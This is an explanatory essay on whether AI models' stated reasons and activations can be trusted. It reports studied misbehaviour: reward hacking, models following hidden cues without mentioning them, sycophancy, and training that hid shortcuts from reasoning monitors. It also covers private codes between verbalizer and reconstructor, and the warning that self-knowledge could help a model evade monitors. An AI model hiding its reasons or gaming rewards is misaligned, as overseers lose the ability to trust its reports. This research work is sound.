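Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". The technical paper is more cautious because the verbalizer is itself a language model and can make things up. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such false claims were common and didn't become rarer with training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore pay more attention to general themes than to details, and to claims that recur at several points in the text. Activation oracles also invent answers, and they can pick up cues from the question. Karvonen and colleagues found that theirs often answered even when they had little evidence.

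Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by adding a short final phase of training in which another language model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they used these rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judging model could check only claims about the text. For example, it could confirm that the hospital's script contains a comment about purging, but not that the guard treated the comment as a sign of danger.

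The verbalizer and reconstructor might also develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer could write "the backup is on tape" whenever the script contains a delete command, and the reconstructor could learn to treat that phrase as a sign of the command. The reconstruction would then be excellent even though the text was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French, and the match got only slightly worse. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that in an artificial setting where the truth was known exactly, pairs trained together consistently came to rely on false wording. The two results are compatible, because "the backup is on tape" is still false in French and still works as a signal.

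Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection. A description has to identify an activation for it to be reconstructed, but the description needn't be right about what the activation does. Suppose a description of the guard's activations reads "text about deleting records; the model is worried about the backup". The first half might be enough to reconstruct the activations, in which case the second half could be wrong without lowering the score.

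The best reply is to change the description and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. They edited the description of one activation so that even numbers were "penalised" rather than "rewarded", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the choice, but not that the state is a belief. An administrator would not need that distinction, because she would already know that an unmentioned reward was influencing the answer.

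She would learn this from the intervention, though, and the description would only have given her an idea of what to try. Šekrst and Geld point out that such checks are hardest where people need them most. Researchers who plant a hidden goal in a model know what a correct description should contain, but nobody knows that for a model in ordinary use.

### Descriptions without causes

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether these tools help predict if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the three tools that read activations led to better predictions than reading the conversation alone. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve how each tool was used, but it did not succeed.

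The descriptions almost always mentioned both the concept that the edit targeted and the behaviour. But when an edit did change the behaviour, an autoencoder's text explicitly linked the concept to the behaviour as its cause for only 0.6% of the claims. An administrator who read such a text about the guard might find "purge", "backup" and "data loss", and still not know whether "purge" or "backup" had raised the estimate.

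Bazzani and Mossing got a similar result when they used descriptions to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance improved early in training and then plateaued, whatever they changed about the tool. They suggest activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in a different case. That seems likely, because an activation comes from a single run on a single input. Suppressing a feature or rewording the comment creates a second run to compare with the first.

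The tools do better at finding what training has put into a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an autoencoder to AI agents investigating the model that secretly exploited scoring flaws. The agents could then find the cause of its odd behaviour without seeing its training data, which they couldn't reliably do with earlier tools. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that an autoencoder trained on the original model also works on lightly retrained versions, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tried. So a hospital that adapted a guard to its own scripts might not need a new autoencoder to examine it.

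### Would a correct description justify the verdict?

Suppose these problems were solved and the administrator had a complete, readable and correct account of how the guard reached 66%. For the sum of 36 and 59, such an account also happens to justify the answer, because a good rough estimate and the right last digit together prove that it is 95, though the false story about carrying the 1 proves it equally well.

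If an account of the guard's internals traced its verdict to the word "purge", the account would not justify the verdict. If it traced the verdict to the untested backup, she would at least know that the guard had used relevant information. But a network can represent a backup as untested when a technician tested it yesterday. The account would describe the system, as MYCIN's record of its rules did, so she would still need evidence about the database.

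A correct account is more useful for showing her when to stop relying on a verdict. If the 66% came mostly from the word "purge", she should give it little weight, even if the guard has been right about most scripts. Discounting the verdict wouldn't make the script safe to run, because the backup might still be broken.

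## Can a model observe its own computation?

If the guard could report on its own activations, the administrator would not need an outside tool to read them. The guard seems well placed to do this, because a language model that explains its verdict in the same conversation can use the activations it computed while reading the script to produce each new word. Someone who sees only the text has no access to those activations.

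She could ask the guard whether anything unusual had happened in its computation, what verdict it would give on another script, or whether the word "purge" had raised its estimate. A model might answer one of these questions well and the others badly, and only the answer about "purge" would help explain the 66%.

### What would count as evidence

A correct answer about itself doesn't show that a model has observed its own computation. It may correctly describe itself as a neural network just because that description was in its training data. Researchers therefore compare the model's explanations of itself with an outsider's, as Nisbett and Wilson did with people. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) state the privileged access hypothesis as the claim that models trained to explain their own computations do so more accurately than other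 models trained to explain those same computations.

Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan set a lower standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They count a report as introspection if it is accurate and the internal state it describes helped to cause it. Their example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. They had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low.

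Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that a patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever hasn't introspected. They reserve "introspection" for a process more reliable than anything an outsider could do with the same amount of computation or less. They repeated the elephant test on four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than that of other models, and did no better than chance at either.

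Temperature is unusually hard for a model to observe, though. The software applies it after the network has computed its probabilities, so the activations may contain no trace of it. The result shows that a model can sound introspective while only judging its own prose, but it provides little evidence about whether a model can observe states that its activations do contain.

### Predicting its own answers

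In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models on roughly 30,000 questions about their own behaviour, such as which letter would come second in their reply to a given prompt. The models had to answer without a chain of thought. To give the outsider a better chance, the researchers trained a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on new kinds of question.

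| Model whose answers had to be predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the difference. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the weaker GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 points in predicting itself. Before the special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer.

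Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although nobody had trained it to predict the new behaviour. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which models trained on fixed explanations described their own changed behaviour more accurately than those explanations did.

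Binder and colleagues suspect that the models simulate themselves. Asked for the second letter of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally produce "Fuji" and answer "u". This would explain why the models failed to predict features of long replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, since a whole story won't fit into one pass through the network. A guard that writes a long chain of thought before its verdict may have the same difficulty.

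If this is right, the model has rerun part of its computation rather than observed it. The administrator could do the same by giving the guard the other script. Such self-prediction might not meet a strict reading of Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition, because running the model once takes an outsider about as much computation as asking it for a prediction. But they cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access.

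### Would a near-identical model do as well?

GPT-4o and Llama differ in their training data and design, so each may predict itself better simply because it resembles itself more. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested for this by including nearly identical models.

They used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table" (an invented example). A model's preference shows in the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

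Preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If a model gives the first sentence 1,000 times the probability of the second, its preference is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The researchers also asked each model directly which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. If a model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of a very similar model, such as one with the same design but different random starting weights.

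None of the 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, showed such an advantage. Their answers were mostly correct, but on pairs where the models disagreed, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, and similarity alone accounted for how well they matched its own. A second experiment, on which of two words should come next, gave the same result.

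These models weren't trained to predict themselves, so Binder's models may have learned something that these lacked. But Binder and colleagues didn't test near twins. Neither did Mayne and colleagues, who took all their swapped explanations from other model families, so the small advantage they found for a model's own explanations could also come from similarity.

This hardly matters if the administrator only wants to know how the guard usually behaves. The guard itself is the closest match, and asking it is easier than finding a similar model. It matters more if she wants to know about one particular verdict, because a model that answers from habits it shares with similar models could give the same answer without having processed the script.

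*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that, without special training, models did better on average than other models at tasks about their own behaviour, such as predicting a particular word of a reply or recognising which version of a question had produced it. A gap that large would be unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.021). But the other models had not been trained on the behaviour they were predicting, so they had less information to work from than the other models in Binder's study.

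Naphade and colleagues also tested where the ability comes from. They trained Qwen3-8B to reply to 500 ordinary questions with particular words drawn from 50 random labels. Afterwards, it was better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question it had never seen in training. So ordinary training can produce accurate self-prediction as a by-product. The simplest explanation is that the model, without observing its own workings, had learned to associate each question with a word and gave that word whether someone asked the question or asked how it would begin its reply.

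In another test, GPT-5.2 predicted what it would decide about a moral dilemma after reasoning step by step, and its predictions were closer to its eventual decisions than its immediate answers were. On the same task, asking Qwen3-32B for a prediction made it draw on more of the text. Copying this broader pattern into a run that asked for an immediate answer reproduced 23.9% of the difference between the immediate answer and the prediction. The researchers suggest that the broader pattern leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may have predicted its decisions better because it thought harder about the dilemma rather than about itself.

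### Noticing a change inside

Researchers can also alter a model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. Jack Lindsey did this with several Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). To find a pattern associated with a word such as "bread", he recorded a model's activations when a prompt asked about that word and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might insert a "thought", added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an inserted thought.

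Claude Opus 4.1, which performed best along with Opus 4, reported and correctly named an inserted thought about 20% of the time when the strength and place in the network were optimal. It had to report the thought before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have inferred the thought from its own text. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never reported a thought. The inserted patterns also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the pattern itself.

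The models may also have made up much of what they reported. Opus 4.1 described one inserted thought as "overly intense", and Lindsey warns that nothing in the experiment supports such details.

In a further test, he forced a model to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it replied that the word was an accident. If he had inserted the activation pattern for "bread" before the forced answer, the model more often said it had meant the word and invented a reason, much like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. Inserting the pattern after the answer had no such effect. The model's explanation was false, but it depended on the model's earlier activations, which is evidence of a real internal check.

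Other researchers have found similar abilities. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues again found no false reports, and the ability was strongest when the model answered as the assistant it had been trained to be. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), which Bengio co-wrote, tested cruder disturbances. The models reported a disturbance at most 12.6% of the time when there was none. When the disturbance was at full strength, most models reported it at least 66% of the time for dropout, which switches off random activations, and at least 95.9% of the time for added random noise.

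### Something odd, or something inside?

A model could pass these tests with a very simple mechanism. For example, unusually large activations might alone make it more likely to write "my activations were altered". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) compares this to a strip of metal that bends in the heat, which responds to temperature without having a thought about it.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea by adding prompts such as "You are obsessed with" a concept, without changing the activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's result with few false reports in ordinary trials, but both also frequently reported an inserted thought after the obsession prompt. When they offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama's accuracy was near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. These models may detect that something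 is odd without detecting that it happened inside them. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that models detect an intervention, such as an inserted concept, far more reliably than they identify it, and that an intervention can itself push a model towards answering yes.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided the bias towards answering yes by having a model identify which of nine sentences they had disturbed. OLMo 3 32B, with no training as an assistant, was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when they made the disturbance at a later layer. A simple classifier that read the model's activations was right 99.1% of the time. The classifier reached 37.2% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 11%. A strong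 disturbance evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so a model could find it without having access to anything subtler.

A state can also affect what a model does without appearing in its reports. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes inserting a pattern associated with pain into a model. The pattern changed the model's behaviour and was still detectable where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the pattern, but without that training it reported it no more often than it reported control patterns, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

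The administrator's problem is different again, because the guard's reaction to "purge" is part of how it normally works, not a disturbance. Even a guard that was excellent at detecting unusual activations would have nothing to report.

### Describing how it works

Li and colleagues tested a model's knowledge of its ordinary workings more directly. They used existing methods to find out how a model worked, then trained both copies of that model and different models to predict the results.

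One task was to describe what a feature represents, given the feature as input. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 on its own features, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B. On whole activations, which the models hadn't seen in training, the gap was much wider, 49.7 to 21.1. The other two tasks were about Qwen3-8B. In one, researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another sentence, such as swapping in "Rome" while it completed "Paris is the capital of". In the other, they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted both whether Qwen's answer would change and what the new answer would be.

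| Change to predict | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some activations replaced | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Hint removed | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Qwen explained itself best, but only after training. Strictly speaking, a trained copy was explaining the original, because the training changed the copy's weights.

In an appendix, Singh and colleagues argue that such an advantage follows from the way the models are built. A model processes its own activations in its own internal format, while any other model must first learn to translate them. The feature results fit this explanation well. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.0 and 77.1 when describing its features, about as well as it did itself. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first taught it to translate the activations. Li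 and colleagues also conclude that similar activations lead to better explanations.

A shared format is still useful because a company could build an explainer more cheaply if the guard needs less training than another model to read its own activations. With 0.8% of the training examples, Llama reached 71% to 89% of its final scores for describing features, while Qwen reached 24% to 66%. But learning to read the format easily doesn't mean that a model monitors itself.

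The argument about format doesn't apply to the hint experiment, in which the models received only text. There, the trained copy of Qwen could have worked out what it would answer if the hint were removed, as in Binder's account of self-simulation.

### Knowing what caused a verdict

The hint experiment comes closest to the question about "purge". A guard that can correctly predict that its verdict would drop without the comment has identified something that influenced it, even if it did so by simulation. However, Qwen learned this from thousands of examples with one kind of hint, and the question specified which words to consider, whereas nobody would have pointed the guard to "purge".

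Binder and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested a different influence. They trained Llama to predict whether the question "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. Its predictions were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o trained on Llama's behaviour. Perhaps another model can easily learn from examples how readily Llama changes its answer when challenged, while Llama's answer to a particular question is harder to predict.

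Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices, such as between apartments, for 100 imaginary people. Each person gave random weights to five features. The models saw only examples of choices, never the weights. When asked in a separate conversation how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that actually drove their choices. Without the training, the models could only guess from common sense, and the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

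So these two models could partly report what drove their decisions. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54² ≈ 0.29), which means many individual reports would have been quite inaccurate. The reports also concerned lasting preferences, which training may have stored as facts about the model. A guard might likewise report that it generally distrusts the word "purge" but be unable to tell whether the word affected its verdict on this script.

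If the guard's explanation doesn't mention "purge", the omission is hard to interpret. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that the process that writes an explanation may never use the feature that drove the answer, or may use it without naming it. The text would look the same either way, so someone has to examine the computation to find out which happened.

### Using a guard's reports about itself

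Even the best-supported ability, noticing a strong disturbance, would make a poor alarm for a hospital. Suppose an attacker or a faulty chip disturbs one run in 1,000, and the model notices 20% of disturbances, as Opus 4.1 did. There were no false reports in 100 trials, but a model with a 3% false-alarm rate would also get that result about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With a 3% rate, 100,000 runs would produce about 20 true alarms and 3,000 false ones. The hospital would need a much longer test before it could rely on the alarms, and the model would still miss 80 of the 100 disturbances.

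Self-prediction is more useful if someone measures its accuracy. The administrator could ask the guard which of 200 small edits would change its verdict, then run it on 20 of them. If most of those 20 predictions were right, she could use the others to decide which edits to test next. If not, she would have wasted little effort. She should still run the guard on any edit that matters.

Better self-knowledge could also make a guard harder to supervise. Naphade and colleagues point out that a model able to foresee its own output could avoid text that a monitor would catch. Lindsey warns that introspection might help a model deceive people. The two most capable models did best in his introspection tests, so later models may be better at introspection. None of these experiments shows that a model that can report the cause of its verdict will do so when it has a reason not to.

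## Can training make stated reasons more accurate?

Even a guard that could report on its own computation might never mention "purge", because nothing in its training rewarded it for doing so. Its developers could try to train it to give more accurate reasons, but they would need examples of correct explanations, and nobody has a list of a network's true reasons. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, point out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on how the particular model behaves, so researchers can't write one set of correct explanations for all models. Every training method therefore rewards a measurable substitute for faithfulness.

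### Naming an influential word

Doi and colleagues chose the effect of single words as their substitute. They blanked out each word of a text in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell:

Influence of a word = P(answer given the full text) − P(answer given the text without the word)

If blanking out "purge" lowered the guard's probability of "unsafe" from 66% to 12%, the word's influence would be 54 percentage points. The training example would then give "purge" as the most important word.

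The researchers trained two Tulu 2 models on explanations of this kind for three simple tasks, using 50,000 explanations at a time. They then asked each model for the most important word in each new text, blanked it out, and counted the explanation as faithful if the model's answer changed. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Task | Faithful before training | Faithful after training |
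|---|---|---|
| Is this post positive or negative? | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| What is this headline about? | 18.5% | 28.1% |

These scores are low partly because removing one word often doesn't change the model's answer when other words support it. Even the training explanations for the posts, which named the word with the largest measured influence, passed only 30.4% of the time. Training the model on the correct answers without explanations left its score for the posts at 14.1%, so the gain came from the explanations.

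Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the model had not been trained to explain. After training on posts, its score rose by 7.2 points on pairs of sentences and 4.4 points on headlines. It picked out words such as "hate" and "not" for posts but "Iraq" and "Google" for headlines, so it hadn't just memorised a list of emotional words. It also got better at another kind of explanation, editing a text so that its own answer would change. But models trained on edited texts instead mostly did not improve on unfamiliar tasks.

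A single word is a very short explanation, and Doi and colleagues expect chains of thought to be much harder to train in this way, since each step would have to influence the later steps as well as the answer. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a more flexible edit to test explanations of reward models, which score other models' answers during training. If an explanation cites a quality such as an answer's tone, a language model rewrites the answer to remove that quality while changing as little else as possible. The reward model's score for the new version then shows whether the quality mattered.

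### Mentioning an influence

Miles Turpin's 2023 experiment found that models never mentioned the pattern that was misleading them, and he later tried to train a model to mention such influences. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with cues that pointed to wrong answers. They selected cases where a cue had changed the answer but the chain of thought didn't mention it. Claude Sonnet 4 then edited the reasoning Llama had written when the cue was absent, so that it reached the wrong answer and gave the cue as the reason. The researchers trained Llama on these edited versions.

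A model other than Llama wrote nearly all of these supposedly honest explanations. The researchers knew that the cue had changed the answer, but they didn't know whether the rest of each explanation described anything that had happened in Llama.

The training used only two kinds of cue, one of which was a black square beside an option. On five other kinds, Llama mentioned the cue in 43% of cue-driven answers, up from 8%.

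Turpin and colleagues then put the model through reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. They deliberately used a faulty program that gave points for the wrong answer whenever a cue pointed to it. Exploiting a fault like this is called reward hacking. All versions of the model learned to follow the cues at least 99% of the time, but they differed greatly in how often they mentioned them:

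| Training before the faulty scoring | Cue-driven answers that mention the cue | All answers that follow the cue without mentioning it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 88% |
| To ignore cues | 1% | 99% |
| To mention cues | 94% | 6% |

The last column is the share of answers that follow the cue multiplied by the share of those answers that don't mention it. For the model trained to mention cues, that is about 1 × (1 − 0.94) = 0.06.

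The faulty program scored only the final answer, so mentioning a cue did not affect the score. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already mentions cues can easily discover the new shortcut by writing about it. When the answer earns points, training reinforces both the answer and the mention.

Before the faulty scoring began, the model followed a cue without mentioning it in 2.5% of answers after training to ignore cues, compared with 6% after training to mention them. Developers who trust their scoring might therefore prefer to train the model to ignore cues, but those whose scoring may have undiscovered faults have more reason to train it to mention them.

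The mentions became less useful as reinforcement learning went on. At first they usually included both the cued answer and the one the reasoning supported. Later, most were more like "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C", from which a reader can't learn what the model would have answered otherwise. The model also began to mention cues almost every time, including when they had made no difference. Turpin and colleagues averaged how often it mentioned cues that mattered and how often it left out cues that didn't. This average peaked at 77% and then fell to 57%, whereas always mentioning the cue would score 50%. If the hospital's guard attributed every verdict to the comments, it would be right about "purge", but the administrator would soon stop reading its explanations.

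### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Hase and Potts count false mentions against a model as well as omissions. Their method turns the prediction test into a reward:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, with a chain of thought, and then answers the same question without the cue.
2. A second language model, the observer, reads the first question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts the second answer.
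3. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain of thought, up to ten times, until the observer gets it right.
4. Training makes the helpful versions more likely and the misleading ones less likely, and the cycle repeats.

They tried this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Before training, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer recognised 12% of the cue-driven answers from the chain of thought. After training, it recognised 87% and wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of the other answers. In the researchers' own comparison, this method improved a combined score for the two kinds of error by 27 points, while Turpin's improved it by 5.

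In one question, a woman ate the last donut, which her husband had been saving for breakfast, and the user said they thought this was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed with the user and argued that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that the act was clearly inconsiderate and that it would normally answer yes, but "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective," and it still answered no. The training made the model's stated reasons more informative. It did not make the model less likely to agree with the user, and Hase and Potts did not intend it to.

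The gains were much smaller when the second question was a related one with no cue. The observer's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, an observer who saw no reasoning also improved, so the model's answers there had become easier to predict rather than its explanations becoming more helpful. Training on cues didn't help with related questions, and training on related questions didn't help with cues.

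The method also hardly worked for cues against an answer, such as a code comment marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's combined score rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favor of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. A guard trained this way might mention that the word "purge" made it more likely to raise a flag, but leave out that a comment like "this does not delete anything" made it less likely to.

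### Explanations that go out of date

Training a model to explain itself can change its behaviour, so an explanation that was accurate before the training may be wrong afterwards. *Introspective Coupling* shows that researchers may not need to keep testing the model and rewriting its explanations to correct for this.

In the experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained to say how its answer would change if a particular cue were removed, using replies that were correct for its original version. The training also penalised it for drifting from its original answers, but its answers still shifted somewhat. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on whether it would refuse a request. Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

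The researchers also copied the model's internal activations from one question into another, at many places in the network, and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects were closely correlated (0.89), compared with 0.53 for a model trained without the penalty. This is better evidence of faithfulness than accurate predictions alone, because it suggests that the explanation depends on much of the same computation as the answer.

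The model could also explain behaviour it had learned separately. The researchers trained it to give particular answers to nonsense questions, without training it on explanations for those answers. It then correctly described the effect of removing a hint from those questions 90.5% of the time. If this works for guards, a company could update one with new scripts without writing new explanations. But so far each model has learned to explain only one kind of cue, and the question asking for an explanation has always identified the cue. An administrator who didn't suspect the comment in her script wouldn't think to ask about it.

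The training explanations don't even have to come from the model being trained. The researchers replaced all of Qwen's training explanations with those of Llama 3.1 8B, which agreed with Qwen's only 53% of the time. Qwen still described its own behaviour better than it described Llama's, but its accuracy fell from 88% to 69%.

### Scoring the report separately

If one grader judges both the answer and the explanation, an accurate explanation may lower a model's score. Suppose the hospital's guard reports that it paid more attention to a comment than to the backup. The grader may then trust the verdict less and mark it down, and training would favour confident explanations that mention no weaknesses.

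OpenAI researchers have worked on "confessions", which are reports that a model writes after its answer. Training rewards the model for making these reports honest. If the report's score doesn't affect the answer's score, the guard loses no reward by reporting that it relied on the comment.

This arrangement removes a reason to give a false report, but the grader still has to determine which reports are true. The grader can check the guard's claim to have read the maintenance log against a record of the files it opened. No such record shows whether the word "purge" influenced the guard, so the grader would have to reword the comment and run the guard again. Without such tests, the grader could only reward reports that sound honest, and a model might learn to report typical faults whether or not it had them.

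### When training hides the reason

Some training makes stated reasons less accurate. Suppose the hospital's guard learns from examples in which the comment always reveals the right verdict, while checking the backup gives the right verdict only 80% of the time. A correct verdict earns one point. The table uses invented numbers to show the guard's average score under three scoring rules.

| What the guard does | No penalty | Half a point off for mentioning the comment | Half a point off for relying on the comment |
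|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the comment and mentions it | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relies on the comment without mentioning it | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Checks the backup instead | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A developer who wants the guard to stop relying on comments might penalize it for mentioning them. The guard then scores highest if it keeps relying on the comment and leaves it out of its written reasoning. Penalizing the guard for relying on the comment would work, because checking the backup would then score highest, but the developer can't tell when to apply that penalty just by reading what the guard writes. With no penalty, mentioning the comment and leaving it out score the same, so whether the guard mentions it may depend on its earlier habits, as seems to have happened in Turpin's experiment.

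Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports this effect in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. During training, words related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

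To combine the three figures, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, mentioning about 89 and leaving 11 unmentioned. A 26% increase would give 126 shortcuts, with about 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned. The number of unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while someone who counted only the telltale words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

The run was small and didn't contribute to any model Google released. In a comparable run where the scoring excluded the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The penalty may not explain why shortcuts became more common, since models often learn more of them during reinforcement learning anyway.

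A penalty can have a similar effect even if it isn't meant to target mentions of shortcuts. Developers often penalise a model for writing text that its original version would have been unlikely to write, so that its language stays natural. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that models trained with this penalty still learned to cheat, but their chains of thought described a real attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text, while the reward for cheating itself outweighed any penalty on it. The penalty in *Introspective Coupling* was mathematically similar, but it applied to the model's answers and left its explanations free to change. Turpin and colleagues used a very weak penalty on the text, and their model still mentioned cues more and more often.

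### Which rewards favour accuracy

A grader that reads only an explanation can reward it for being clear, polite or convincing. In the study by Chen and colleagues, how convincing people found an explanation was almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model's answers. Rewarding explanations that people like would therefore favour reasons that sound acceptable, whether or not they are accurate. Training a guard to imitate reasons that another model wrote to fit the correct label, as GuardReasoner did, has the same effect.

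Training rewards accurate reasons when the score depends on what the model does after someone changes the input. Doi and colleagues delete a word, while Hase and Potts remove a cue. In both cases, an explanation that misidentifies what influenced the model tends to score badly, even if it is convincing.

Training can also make an explanation accurate by changing the behaviour it describes. If the guard gives the untested backup as its reason but is reacting to the word "purge", it could learn either to mention "purge" or to base its verdict on the backup. Both would make its explanation more accurate, but only the second would improve its verdicts. The Scientist AI's training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities, and the system could likewise remove an inconsistency by changing either its reasons or its verdict. A developer who wants better verdicts has to reward them as well as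 accurate explanations, without penalising the system for stating a bad reason that it did use.

All these methods improve explanations mainly for the kinds of influence that someone tests. Nobody would have put the word "purge" on a list of cues before the guard began reacting to it. Doi and colleagues' procedure could help because it tries every word instead of relying on a list. A developer could run it on a few thousand old scripts, collect the words that affected the verdict for no good reason, and use them as cues in Hase and Potts's training. The procedure would still miss influences that don't depend on any single word, such as a particular programmer's style.

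## Can a justification be good if it is not how the answer was reached?

The administrator mainly wants to know whether the script will destroy patient records. If the guard gives her an argument she can check from beginning to end, perhaps it doesn't matter whether that argument played any part in how the guard reached 66%. Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification allows scientists to justify their conclusions this way, and some AI researchers aim to have language models do the same.

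In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call a model's reasoning legible if a person, or another system that people trust, can follow it well enough to spot any error. They distinguish legibility from explaining how the model reasoned, and they consider correctness more important than understanding when the stakes are high.

Whether they are right depends on how good the check is. Suppose half of the guard's arguments are sound, and the administrator accepts 95% of the sound ones and 5% of the unsound ones. The chance that an argument she accepts is sound is then:

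0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05) = 95%

Now suppose the guard's training has rewarded it for arguments that people accept, so that she accepts 60% of its unsound arguments. The chance that an argument she accepts is sound falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%, even if the argument is word for word the same. The origin of an argument is irrelevant only if her check catches every error, and the weaker the check, the more she needs to know about what produced the argument.

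### Proofs that a computer checks

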